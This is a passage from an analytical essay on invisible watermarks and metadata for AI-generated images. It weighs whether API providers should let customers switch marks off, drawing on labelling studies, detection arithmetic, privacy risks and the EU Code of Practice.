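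This sample can't show why the other 29 posts had no label. Their creators may have used a model that adds no mark, removed the mark, or posted a marked file that the network ignored. The true rate could also be lower than 33%. The researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they could see clear signs of it, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Networks had put AI labels on five posts in which the researchers could find no clear evidence of AI.

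Labels were much more common on AI-generated posts found by searching for words like "genai" and "madewithai". People who write "made with AI" in a caption are presumably more willing to label the picture and less likely to strip its metadata. Labelling therefore works best on posts whose authors already disclose that they used AI.

### What labels do to belief

An invisible watermark affects viewers only after somebody turns it into a notice, so experiments on visible labels are the best guide to its effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few that can detect side effects. In its survey, 1,354 people judged whether news posts with pictures were true. The posts paired both AI-generated and human-made pictures with both true and false claims. An earlier experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduce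 belief in AI-generated images, but all of its images were misleading, so it couldn't show how labels affect honest posts or unlabelled ones.

As lawmakers hope, labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated pictures. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures, and more hesitant to believe true claims that came with labelled AI pictures. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut for deciding whether a claim was true, although it only describes the picture's origin.

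Researchers had already seen a similar effect with fact-check warnings. When some posts have a warning, people trust the others more because they assume those have passed a check. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. The assumption is even less safe with AI labels, because no one has checked the unlabelled posts for accuracy and many contain AI images that the network missed.

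Whether labelling reduces belief in false posts overall depends on how many of them get a label. Let *L* be the share of false posts that carry one, *b* the average fall in belief in those posts, and *c* the average rise in belief in the unlabelled ones. Labelling helps overall only if

$$L\,b>(1-L)\,c$$

If a third of false posts have a label, *b* has to be more than twice as large as *c*. Rijsbosch and colleagues found about that rate for deepfakes, and counting false posts illustrated with ordinary photographs would lower *L* further. Labelling more AI images would improve the balance, but the photographs would remain unlabelled however well the marks worked.

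The evidence from text is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment on a random sample of UK adults, half of whom saw an article with an AI label and half the same article without one. People thought the labelled version was less accurate, but the label's other effects were limited. Some earlier experiments had found no significant effect on credibility. Altay and Gilardi found that a label lowered trust in headlines even when the headlines were true or written by people, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole article.

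Studies of how labels affect sharing and engagement have had mixed results. Li and Yang found that labelling text had no significant effect on people's intention to share it, and Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs and found no effect on engagement (both cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues). In newer studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues, labelled content got less engagement. If labelled content usually gets less engagement, people who earn money from views have a reason to avoid the label.

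Hameleers and Marquart found that a misinformation warning maliciously placed on authentic content can make people doubt it. An AI label on genuine photographs, such as those of politicians that Google's detector flagged, could plausibly do the same. A social network that displayed detector results automatically would show the error to everyone who saw the post.

### Losses that a fixed mark can prevent

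In the September upload test, 23 of the 59 uploads got no label. Two of the 17 files, both from the generator Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark, and they account for five of the 23. In the other 18 cases, the file had a machine-readable mark when the researchers posted it. So if every generator in the test had added a fixed mark, it would have prevented at most five of the missing labels.

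A fixed watermark would make more difference to files that pass through an app before reaching a social network. Converting the card firm's fox picture to JPEG removes the metadata, so a network that reads only metadata can't identify it, but one that reads SynthID could still label it. TikTok lists only C2PA metadata and its own AI effects as detection methods, so the picture would probably appear there without a label. X might detect it if it does read the watermark.

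A fixed mark also prevents customers from switching marking off before the model makes a picture, a loss that no later step can repair. A network that starts reading SynthID next year can label fox pictures that people posted this year if they contain the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues also found AI labels on older posts, and some networks may have added them long after the upload.

The API provider can't control whether a social network ignores the watermark or puts its label in a description that nobody opens. Pictures made with downloaded models don't carry the provider's mark at all. A reader may also see a real photograph of a flood with a false date and trust it more because it has no AI label, and the provider's mark can't correct that.

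## The argument for an invisible mark that no customer can remove

No later step can restore a mark that the generator never added. That is the main reason for taking the choice away from customers. The full argument has four premises:

1. Marks help people and platforms recognise AI images.
2. People who mean to deceive are the likeliest to use an off switch.
3. An invisible mark costs honest customers little.
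4. The API provider can apply the mark more reliably than anyone downstream.

If all four are true, the API provider should put an invisible mark in every image and offer no setting that removes it. The conclusion also depends on a judgement that finding more deceptive images is worth whatever honest customers lose.

Google and OpenAI have both argued publicly that marks help people. Kohli and Richardson (2025), in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, present Google's checks as a way to find out whether AI created or edited a picture. OpenAI says that people who can verify where media comes from can interpret it with more confidence. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, says it often uses SynthID tools and treats a detected watermark as a very strong sign of AI.

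The claim that deceivers would use an off switch is mostly inferred from their motive. Google doesn't appear to have published how many customers used Imagen's switch, or why.

### How coverage changes the value of a missing mark

If a detector has no false positives, finding a mark proves that AI was involved, even if few AI images carry one. The share of AI images that carry a mark matters when the detector finds nothing.

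This example uses invented figures. Of a million images, 300,000 are AI-made, and the detector finds 95% of marks with no false positives. If 95% of the AI images have a mark, that is 285,000 images, and the detector finds the mark in 270,750 of them. It finds nothing in the other 29,250 AI images or in the 700,000 images made without AI. The chance that an image with no detected mark is AI-made is therefore 29,250 in 729,250, or about 4%. If only 60% of the AI images have a mark, the detector misses 129,000 of them, and the chance rises to about 16%.

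In general,

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{no mark found})=\frac{a(1-cr)}{1-acr}$$

where *a* is the share of images that are AI-made, *c* is coverage and *r* is the share of marks the detector reads. Better detectors can't make up for low coverage. At 60% coverage, even a detector that read every mark would leave the chance at about 15%.

Nobody knows what share of AI-generated images carries a watermark. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 19 of them (38%). That figure counts systems rather than images, and it predates both OpenAI's adoption of SynthID and the start of the EU's marking rules.

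### Who would use the switch

High overall coverage can hide a serious gap among deceptive images. A second illustration uses the same million images and the same detector, but assumes that 1% of the AI images, or 3,000, are deceptive and that only the people who make them switch the mark off. Coverage is then 99% overall and zero among the deceptive images.

The table compares this with three other situations. In one, the API has no switch, but half of the deceptive images still end up unmarked because their makers use a downloaded model or strip the watermark.

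| Situation | Deceptive images detected, out of 3,000 | Chance that an image with no detected mark is AI-made | Chance that it is a deceptive AI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks at all | 0 | 30% | 0.30% |
| Off switch, used only by deceivers | 0 | 2.5% | 0.42% |
| No switch, half the deceptive images still unmarked | 1,425 | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| No switch, every deceptive image marked | 2,850 | 2.1% | 0.02% |

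Across the last three rows, the chance that an image with no detected mark is AI-made barely changes, while the share of deceptive images detected goes from none to nearly all. A company that reported only its overall coverage would omit that share, which is the most important figure.

The off switch also makes a missing mark misleading. Deceptive AI images make up 0.30% of all the images. When only deceivers opt out, the detector filters out most of the honest AI images, and deceptive images make up 0.42% of the rest. A viewer who treated a missing mark as a sign of safety would be slightly worse off than one who hadn't checked.

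In practice some honest customers would switch the mark off too, for instance to get repeatable images. If a share *d* of the AI images is deceptive, and deceivers and honest customers opt out at rates *u* and *h*, the deceptive share of the opted-out images is

$$\frac{du}{du+(1-d)h}$$

If *d* is 1%, every deceiver opts out and 4% of honest images are opted out, about 20% of the images made with the mark off are deceptive. Although deceivers are 25 times as likely to use the switch, the other 80% of those images are honest. So the premise can be true even when most of the people who lose the switch never meant any harm, and much then depends on how little the mark burdens them. Coverage is 95% overall, the same as in the better case of the first illustration, but still zero among the deceptive images.

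On an API, the deployer controls the watermark setting, but the person deceiving others may be one of its end users. If the card firm turns the watermark off to make its results repeatable, all its end users get unmarked pictures. People who want unmarked pictures to deceive others could then learn about the app and move to it.

### What viral fakes show about motive

Some makers of misleading pictures don't avoid watermarks. In July 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it that had survived screenshots, according to TNW's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. Gizmodo had earlier found the watermark in several viral fakes, including one of Donald Trump and Bill Clinton in a compromising position.

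These cases counter the objection that a deceiver will always pick a tool without marks. But we can learn little from them about how common such carelessness is, because this method identifies only the fakes that have a readable mark. Some of the makers may also have been joking.

The cases don't straightforwardly support removing the switch, either. People who never think about watermarks would probably leave a default-on mark alone. Removing the switch helps only with people who would turn the mark off in settings but wouldn't try anything harder to remove it.

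Suppose the 3,000 deceptive images come in equal numbers from people who leave defaults alone, people who would switch the watermark off but do nothing more, and people who would download a model or attack the watermark. A mark that is on by default but can be switched off would be in 1,000 of the images, and the detector would find 950. A mark that can't be switched off would be in 2,000, and the detector would find 1,900. Removing the switch doubles the number found, but the whole gain comes from the second group, so it would be almost nothing if that group were very small.

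### Deceivers who download a model or strip the mark

Anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip the marking step, and no API setting affects that. WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video and AI, pointed out this gap in its comments on the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice. It wrote that individuals who use open weights informally have no marking duty at any point, and that they include disinformation actors "who face zero friction". It proposed that companies build marking into a model during training, that people who adapt the model preserve it where they can, and that hosting sites keep or add marks.

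Other hosted tools leave a similar gap. TNW's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that many of them have little incentive to adopt provenance standards and that OpenAI's marks don't cover the images they produce. Someone who wants to deceive people may only have to switch to one of these tools to avoid an API's mark.

The usual reply is that a safeguard doesn't have to stop everyone. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says the realistic aim is to make evasion hard enough that people can identify most AI content. It expects watermarking to work mainly for popular models and be of limited use in high-stakes settings.

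People can also evade a watermark by removing it. The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, notes that people have built tools that they say remove SynthID. It also saw Google's detector miss an AI image that somebody had photographed from a screen, which takes no technical skill.

Even so, an off switch is a better tool for a deceiver than any of these. It is free, works every time and leaves the picture undamaged, whereas people can usually recognize a photograph of a screen. Someone who strips a fixed mark will also find it hard to claim later that they only chose an ordinary setting. If a free website could remove the watermark cleanly in one click, using it would be hardly more trouble than changing a setting, and the case for fixing the mark would weaken until the designers made a watermark that the site couldn't remove.

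### Extra trust in unmarked images

The implied truth effect may also make unmarked fakes more convincing. Networks turn only some marks into labels, so experiments with partial labelling are the closest test. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. Two groups saw labels on three of the AI images, and a control group saw no labels.

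On a scale from 0 to 1, labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 and raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 0.02. Most of that rise seems to have been in belief in real photographs, which is harmless. For unlabelled AI images the rise was 0.011 and not statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 participants, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Telling people how labelling works may not solve this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work on credibility warnings in which the effect persisted after researchers explained the policy.

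With the German figures, labelling lowers average belief in fake images as long as networks label more than about one in six of them, even if belief in the rest rises by the full 0.02. But the rise might be larger once people expect nearly every AI image to have a label.

The objection is stronger against an off switch than against a fixed mark. When customers can turn the mark off, the deceptive images are the ones that gain the extra trust. With a fixed mark, some of those images are marked, though fakes from downloaded models stay unmarked and still gain that trust.

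### What honest customers pay

Most people can't see a good invisible watermark, so it does little direct harm to the picture. The greater harm comes when software reads the mark and shows viewers a label. YouTube applies AI labels automatically when it finds SynthID or C2PA metadata, and Rijo reports that uploaders can't adjust those labels. He also repeats a figure, which an advertising trade body attributes to New York University's business school, that AI labels cut the click rate on adverts by 31.5%. An advertiser who paid for an API with a fixed mark could reasonably dispute the claim that the mark does customers little harm.

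Readers' suspicion that a picture is AI-made seems to cause much of the damage to an outlet, whether or not the picture is labelled. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. But people who thought the picture was AI-made wanted the newsletter less and rated the outlet lower, by about ten percentage points, even when the photograph was real. Labels slightly reduced this effect. People formed these beliefs themselves, so some may have suspected the picture because they already distrusted the outlet.

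A defender of fixed marks can answer that an honest business shouldn't depend on viewers not knowing how it made its pictures. That argument works for an advert showing a hotel room that doesn't exist, but less well for a photographer who used AI to remove a lamp post, because a label based on the watermark may suggest that the whole scene is invented. Networks could reduce the harm by using wording that covers editing, or by checking the metadata for details when it survives.

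The invisible mark barely affects the picture, but it sometimes disadvantages the person who publishes it. The premise that the mark does customers little harm is weakest for commercial work shown on platforms that label images automatically.

### Watermarks that identify an account

A mark can also expose the person who made the picture. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026), in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive*, show that this can happen even with a "zero-bit" watermark, which has no payload and can only be present or absent. The provider gives each account its own secret key. Somebody who holds all the keys runs every account's detector on an image and picks the account with the highest score:

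$$\hat e(x)=\arg\max_{e}D_{k_e}(x)$$

Here *x* is the image, *kₑ* is the key for account *e*, and *D* is the detection score. The result counts only if that score also passes the key's threshold.

A cartoonist might sell birthday cards under her own name and publish political cartoons anonymously, using one API account for both. Anyone with the keys could connect the two. An app's end users share the deployer's account, so they would be harder to identify unless the app passes on something that distinguishes them.

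Aremu and colleagues tested their method with nine text watermarks (including SynthID's text version) and three image watermarks, and it identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs with each one. The test had only 16 accounts and allowed 1% false positives per key. With 10,000 accounts, about 100 wrong keys would pass their thresholds for any one image, so the result may not hold for an API with a realistic number of accounts.

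An outsider without keys could sometimes identify the account behind an image too. After training on 4,000 images from each of the 16 accounts, a classifier named the source of new images correctly 91% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The test used Tree-Ring, a watermark that a diffusion model adds through its starting noise, and the accounts' watermarks differed in the shape and size of the pattern as well as in a secret number. The researchers didn't test SynthID's image watermark or try the outsider's method on edited images. The classifier also needed thousands of images from each account, and few people publish that many under a known name.

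Aremu and colleagues argue that a watermark is useful even though providers already log requests, because the logs stay with the provider, while the watermark travels with the picture and works for anyone given access to the detectors and keys. A police force that obtained the keys for one investigation could keep using them on other pictures.

When every account shared one key, identification fell to about the level of guessing. The provider can then no longer trace an abuser from the picture alone, but viewers can still learn that AI made it, which is all the argument for a fixed mark requires. WITNESS makes a similar distinction for metadata. It wants information about tools and models to be mandatory, and information that can be traced to individuals to be protected by default.

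This matters more when the mark is mandatory, because the cartoonist can't opt out. A provider that doesn't let customers turn the watermark off therefore has a stronger duty to keep account identifiers out of it, and to tell customers whether it has done so.

### Why the API provider should add it

The API provider handles every image before any customer does. It can build the marking step once, keep the encoder and its keys on its own servers, and run a matching detector. If thousands of deployers each had to do this, some would choose weak watermarks, some would make mistakes and some would skip it. Bontcheva and colleagues recognise that it is efficient to use marking techniques built in at the model level.

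The deployer does have the advantage of handling the picture last. If the card firm adds a watermark after cropping and compressing the fox, those edits can't damage it. A fixed mark doesn't prevent the firm from doing this. It only ensures that the picture has a watermark if the firm doesn't add one. Two watermarks might interfere with each other, though, so the firm would have to test for that.

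Reliability also depends on whether the provider does what it promises. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) argues that companies have weak incentives to deploy robust marks that outsiders can audit, and that watermarking may become symbolic compliance. It calls for technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. A deployer can test a few images with a public checker, but that won't show whether the provider marks every image or how often the detector fails on other people's images.

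### One company's watermark as gatekeeper

Google wants SynthID to become a standard, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling*, and its competitor OpenAI has adopted it. If lawmakers required a robust invisible mark and SynthID were the only one good enough, smaller API providers might need permission from Google, a competitor, to sell images. Google would also influence who can check pictures and on what terms. Rijo reports that Google's public detector limits daily use and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. A newspaper checking a leaked picture might not want Google to keep that fingerprint.

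A fixed mark can use a system other than SynthID. EBU describes Meta's watermark, Content Seal, and a separate detector from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But when companies use different systems, a person with an unfamiliar picture has to try several detectors, and the alternatives to SynthID may be weaker. In July 2026 Reuters found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

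Checking images is easier with one dominant watermark than with several competing ones, but dominance gives the watermark's owner power. A rule that set a minimum performance, required detectors to accept queries in a common format and let outsiders audit the results would ease both problems. Each provider could still choose its own watermark without letting customers turn it off.

### Watermark, metadata and label

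The four premises support an invisible watermark better than any other kind of fixed mark. Removing the watermark takes some effort, so withholding an off switch keeps it on images from people who won't make that effort. The watermark also leaves the picture looking the same, and the provider is well placed to add it. It remains unclear how many deceivers would use an off switch but not bother to remove the watermark another way, how much automatic labels burden honest publishers, and whether the watermark identifies anyone.

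The argument about deceivers gives much less support to metadata that customers can't turn off, since anyone who wants to remove metadata can just take a screenshot. The better reasons for keeping it on are that it gives honest users more detail than a watermark can, it doesn't alter the pixels or prevent repeatable images, and only the provider's own signature can show that the provider made the file. Receiving a signed file is also little burden for a customer, provided the record leaves out prompts and personal details.

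A fixed visible label would do the most to help people recognise AI images, because it needs no detector and no cooperation from a social network. But the rest of the argument for a compulsory mark doesn't hold for a visible label. Deceivers can crop it out, while honest customers have it on every picture, even those that couldn't mislead anyone. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels lowered belief in posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true. The API provider is also badly placed to design the label, since it doesn't know whether the image will appear on a phone screen or a printed card, or which language the recipient reads. The deployer usually knows both.

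## Legitimate uses for unmarked images, and conditions for allowing them

Some customers have legitimate reasons for wanting unmarked images, which a mandatory watermark rules out for everyone. Many of these customers could manage with less than a full exemption. A designer who objects to a logo in the corner only needs the visible label removed, and a person who fears being traced needs metadata without personal details. A test engineer may need a watermark that is identical every time, or just a saved copy of an earlier image.

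### Repeatable software tests

Software testing is the best documented of these uses, because Google Cloud told Imagen customers in its guide to turn off the watermark if they wanted repeatable images. The notes for Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI models, describe the watermark and the seed, the setting that makes images repeatable, as "mutually exclusive" on Vertex AI. They also list no seed setting for Imagen in Google AI Studio, so testers who wanted the same picture twice had to use Vertex AI without the watermark.

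What those testers needed was repetition, and a provider could offer that with the watermark on.

A stored copy is often even better, and only tests of the model itself need new images. If the card firm is testing whether its app puts the logo in the right corner, a saved fox image is better than a new one, because any failure must come from the firm's own code. Saved files also remain usable after a model is retired, whereas a test that relied on Imagen's seeds would have stopped working when Google shut Imagen down.

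### Research datasets

At least two kinds of study need unmarked images. One measures how a watermark changes an image. Gowal and colleagues, for example, had raters look for flaws in AI-generated images with and without a watermark, a comparison that requires unmarked images.

Researchers may need unmarked images to train a program that recognises AI images from the traces a generator leaves. If every AI image in the training set has a watermark and no photograph does, the program may learn to spot the watermark instead. It would then fail on images from downloaded models, which have none. Researchers could avoid this by watermarking the photographs too, but Google keeps SynthID's encoder behind a service. Running the photographs through Google's AI editor would add the watermark, but probably the generator's traces as well. This argument is based on how such programs learn rather than on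 a recorded case of a study stopped by a watermark that couldn't be turned off. Researchers can also get unmarked images from a downloaded model, unless they are studying a particular company's generator.

Most other datasets can use watermarked images. An invisible watermark is unlikely to matter to someone collecting pictures of foxes to train an animal classifier, and it lets later users find the AI images and remove them.

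The EU's Code of Practice (Bontcheva et al.) requires signatories to give independent researchers free use of their detectors, with no limit on the number of requests, but it doesn't entitle them to unmarked output.

### Technical and medical images

An invisible watermark slightly changes pixel values, which could matter when software measures them, for example to find the edge of a tumour. Whether such a small change would ever mislead the software is an open question, and the answer probably varies by program. Signed metadata leaves the pixels unchanged, so users of such software may have a case for omitting the watermark but little reason to refuse metadata too.

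EU guidance treats technical processing inside a medical device, such as drawing contours or a heatmap on a scan, as a minor alteration that needs no mark (European Commission, 2026). But a mark would be useful on a scan generated entirely by AI, because a hospital that used one for training would want staff to be able to tell it from a patient's.

The Commission also exempts 3D meshes and point clouds, but not the images that software renders from them. It accepts a weaker mark for some closed products. For example, a car's navigation system can rely on metadata alone if technical measures stop its images from leaving the product. Images that a video game generates live and never stores may need no mark if marking isn't technically feasible and players know the content is AI-generated.

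### Film and advertising drafts

The clearest customer complaint about drafts concerns a visible label. Lashari reported that when an image with Google's star was used in Flow, Google's video tool, the star was treated as an object in the scene and stayed, moved or warped from frame to frame. Earlier images had carried only invisible marks such as SynthID, which, according to the same post, "did not interfere with workflows". This is one user's account, but it covers both kinds of mark in the same work.

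The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms the EU's exemption for film drafts. The exemption is of little benefit to a studio if the API automatically adds an invisible watermark.

Studios could have two better reasons to object. Metadata in a leaked storyboard could reveal which tool the studio used and when, but the studio can deal with that by recording less. Repeated editing is harder to solve. If an artist sends a picture through an API ten times, the provider may watermark it each time, and the small changes could plausibly add up to something visible. Lashari's complaint doesn't include this problem. A provider could reduce it by checking for its own watermark first and adding another only if the old one had become weak.

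### People whom metadata could endanger

A human rights worker may want to hide a witness's face in footage. Under the EU guidelines, blurring or pixelating the face needs no mark, but replacing it with an AI-generated face does. If the worker replaces the face, the danger comes mainly from the information in the mark.

WITNESS asked for metadata to exclude personal information by default. It also wanted companies to be free to delete personal details from a provenance record when the person concerned asks, or when the record doesn't need them. It did not ask for unmarked images, and it opposed exempting creative work from disclosure. In its comments on the same draft of the Code, Google warned that attackers could use personal details, device identifiers or certificates in a manifest to dox people, publishing their private information so that others can harass them.

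Leaving out names may not be enough. A provider that makes a million images a day makes about 12 a second, so anyone with both the provider's request logs and a manifest timestamped to the second can narrow the source to about a dozen requests. Deleting those logs sooner would protect the worker more than removing a watermark that every account shares.

Reducing metadata doesn't help a worker for whom any sign of AI is dangerous. If she uses AI to change one face in genuine footage, a government might dismiss the footage as fake because a detector found a watermark in it. This is the best privacy argument for allowing unmarked images, although the example is hypothetical. But if she publishes the footage without a mark, viewers can't learn that the face is artificial unless she tells them.

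### Industry objections to compulsory marks

Google's response to the Code's second draft, published in the German parliament's lobby register, makes the most detailed case that the rules are disproportionate. Google argued that the AI Act requires machine-readable marking but does not specify two layers, so one state-of-the-art layer should be enough. It added that signed manifests would slow large services and take up storage, and that such demands would deter companies from signing the Code.

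The final Code keeps both layers for images that people can share online, but it gives way on several details:

- One layer is enough for closed products such as the navigation system.
- A company that wants to rely on a single technique can use its own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist. The second draft had demanded independently verified ones.
- The ban on removing marks, which covered every kind in the second draft, now covers only metadata.

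The narrower ban partly addresses another of Google's objections. Google had argued that some customers have "entirely legitimate reasons" to remove a provider's watermark, because they want to use one that better suits their product. It pointed out that many of these customers would be legally required to mark the images themselves. This argument supports letting customers replace a mark, but not letting them publish images without one.

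Google signed the Code anyway, but in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) repeated the company's worry that regulation was becoming more complex while the technology was still changing. The Code provides for a review at least every two years to keep its rules from becoming outdated, according to the page presenting Bontcheva and colleagues' work.

By the end of July 2026, about 190 organisations had signed, and the European Commission (2026) says about half were small and recent companies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs all signed the part on machine-readable marks. With so many signatories, it is hard to argue that the rules are unworkable. Compliance may still be expensive, because companies that couldn't afford it could have chosen not to sign.

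For small firms, DIHK, the German chambers of commerce, asked in *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI regulation should be user-friendly* for thresholds below which the duties wouldn't apply. The Commission's guidelines take the cost of marking into account, but the test of technical feasibility is objective and doesn't depend on a particular company's resources. The Code gives small firms some relief by letting signatories with fewer than a million monthly users charge for unusually heavy use of a detector that is expensive to run, though they may never charge regulators, the media or researchers.

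Many of the other objections concern visible disclosure and are often cited too broadly:

- The EBU (2026) and private broadcasters wrote to the Commission on 17 June that its draft definition of a deepfake would cause "systematic over-labelling" of trusted media.
- A joint industry letter published by BSA, a software trade group, warned that blanket disclosure would overload people with information.
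- The Next Web's *Retailers want AI-generated ads exempt from EU transparency rules* reports a request from a retail association to exempt advertising.

The broadcasters got part of what they wanted in the final guidelines. Whether something is a deepfake depends partly on what the audience expects, so the Commission considers ordinary special effects in a film unlikely to count. The retailers got less, because the guidelines include realistic consumer goods in what a deepfake can show. An invisible watermark doesn't by itself add a visible notice to an advert or a news report, so these three complaints are a reason for letting users turn it off only where a social network turns the watermark into a label.

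### What the privacy objection achieved

WITNESS got part of what it asked for. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to add useful details to the metadata "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information". If personal information is strictly necessary, or an end user asks to include it, the Code recommends storing it separately from the record that AI made the image.

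WITNESS wanted the final Code to require the exclusion of personal data. The Commission's guidelines are firmer on this than the Code, since they say that marking should not involve information about the creator. The Code also has no explicit right to have personal details redacted, although its exception for "legitimate processing" may cover it. It leaves most details about tools and models optional, whereas WITNESS wanted them to be compulsory.

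This addresses an API customer's fear of being identified, but it doesn't help the human rights worker who can't risk any sign of AI. A provider that wanted to help her would need a way to grant exceptions.

### Five ways to allow exceptions

A provider could give everyone a switch, or it could attach conditions. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Who checks | If an unmarked image leaks | Cost to small developers | Cost to privacy |
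|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free switch | Nobody | Nothing in the image shows that AI made it | None | None beyond normal account records |
| Approval by account or project | The provider, before it grants access | The provider can only list the approved customers | An application and a wait | The customer has to explain its work |
| Approval with logs | The provider, before and after | The provider can look for the image in its log | The same, and perhaps a fee | The provider keeps a record of what each customer made |
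| Contract to add an equivalent mark | The deployer, and perhaps an auditor | It stays unmarked if it leaks before the deployer marks it | A watermark, a signing certificate and a detector | Low, if the new mark contains no personal details |
| Closed environment | Software that controls what leaves | It stays unmarked if somebody gets round the export controls | Low if the provider runs it, high if the developer must | The host may be able to see the work |

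Google's switch on Imagen came close to letting users turn off the watermark freely. That design suits small developers and people who don't want to explain why they need unmarked images, but it is equally convenient for people who want to deceive, and they are the most likely to use it.

**Approval** works better for a project than for a whole account. If the card firm's whole account is exempt, its public app can produce unmarked pictures too, whereas an exemption for one test project leaves the app's watermark in place. The provider could also set an expiry date and a daily limit, and forbid the customer from passing on requests from end users. Google already reserved the weakest level of Imagen's safety filter for approved customers, so such a process is practical. But a reviewer sees only what the applicant writes, so a deceiver can describe an invented research project. An honest developer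 working alone may also give up on the form. Approval suits the human rights worker poorly too, because she would have to tell a company who she is and why she is in danger.

**Logs** help identify unmarked images after a leak. For each image, a log could hold the project number and a fingerprint that still matches after small edits. China's rule on unlabelled images uses logs in a similar way, although there the file keeps its hidden metadata. If the provider's public checker also searched the log, anyone who uploaded a leaked image could learn that AI had made it, and the checker wouldn't need to name the customer. This would work only for as long as the provider kept the log, and some matches would be wrong because similar images can have similar fingerprints.

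The log creates a new privacy risk, because somebody could steal it or a court could demand it. Storing fingerprints without prompts or images would limit the damage. Where signatories use logs to help identify their output, the Code requires them to let users control what is logged and how long it is kept. Customers can't have that much control over a log meant to catch abuse, because an abuser would delete the entry.

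**A contract** suits a deployer that edits pictures heavily and wants to add its own watermark at the end. The contract would have to define what counts as an "equivalent" watermark, for instance by setting a minimum detection rate after a fixed list of edits and requiring a detector that the public can use. Without such a test, a deployer could add a weak watermark and claim to have complied. The provider can't see the finished picture before publication, so it would have to check occasional samples or wait for a complaint. Large companies can afford this arrangement more easily than a three-person start-up.

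**A closed environment** lets people and programs work with unmarked images on a controlled server, which marks any file that leaves. Someone could still photograph or screenshot the display. A provider could reduce this risk by showing people a watermarked copy while programs work on the unmarked pixels. When safeguards confine marked images to a limited group, the Code also allows a company to restrict its detector to that group, so it doesn't have to run a public one.

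### A team that needs the same 500 images every night

A test team that must generate the same 500 images every night and never publishes them may need an exemption, depending on what it is testing.

If the team is testing its own software, it should generate the images once and save them. Generating 500 new images a night would cost $20, or $7,300 a year, at an assumed four cents each. Saving 500 images of two megabytes each would take one gigabyte. The watermark makes no difference to these tests because the saved files never change.

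If the team wants to know whether the provider has changed the model, it has to request new images. A repeatable watermark would let it compare every pixel with the saved set. If the watermark varies, the team can accept small differences, but it has to choose the limit carefully. Suppose each image has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit when nothing is wrong, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a night is

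$$1-(1-0.001)^{500}\approx 0.39$$

so the test would fail on about two nights in five for no reason. To bring that down to one night in a hundred, the team would need a false alarm rate of about 0.002% per image. A looser limit would achieve this, but the test might then miss a small change in the model.

The team needs unmarked output only if it must detect changes that small and the provider can't make the watermark repeat. Each of the five designs would then work differently:

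- **Free switch:** The team can start tonight. The main risk is an accident, in which a programmer copies the test settings into the public app and every customer starts getting unmarked pictures.
- **Approval:** The provider can approve the 500 requests themselves instead of the whole project. It stores a hash of each combination of model, prompt, seed and settings, and watermarks anything that isn't on the list. Someone who stole the team's API key could then get only the same 500 unmarked pictures. The team would have to apply again whenever it changed a prompt.
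- **Approval with logs:** The log stays small, because identical images have identical fingerprints. After a year and 182,500 images, it still needs only 500 fingerprints, plus new ones if the model changes. It reveals little about the team beyond the contents of its test set.
- **Contract:** A duty to mark images before publication never takes effect, because the team doesn't publish any. It would protect nobody if an image leaked, and setting up a second watermark for it would waste the team's money.
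- **Closed environment:** The team runs its test on the provider's servers. The software generates the images, compares them with the saved set and deletes them, so only the scores leave. If a test fails, an engineer can inspect a watermarked copy.

The closed environment also has the best support in EU law. The Commission's exemption for drafts in closed workflows also covers product development, so nightly test images plausibly qualify. The separate exemption for business output fits less well because it requires strictly technical content, and a picture of a fox is unlikely to qualify. Conventus Law, writing about the draft guidelines, called that exemption "materially narrower than the term suggests".

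If the provider doesn't offer such an environment, the list of 500 approved requests is the next best choice. The team could keep its tests on its own computers, and a leak would expose a small set of pictures that the provider had already seen. The provider could also check that list far more easily than a promise about how the team would use an open-ended exemption.
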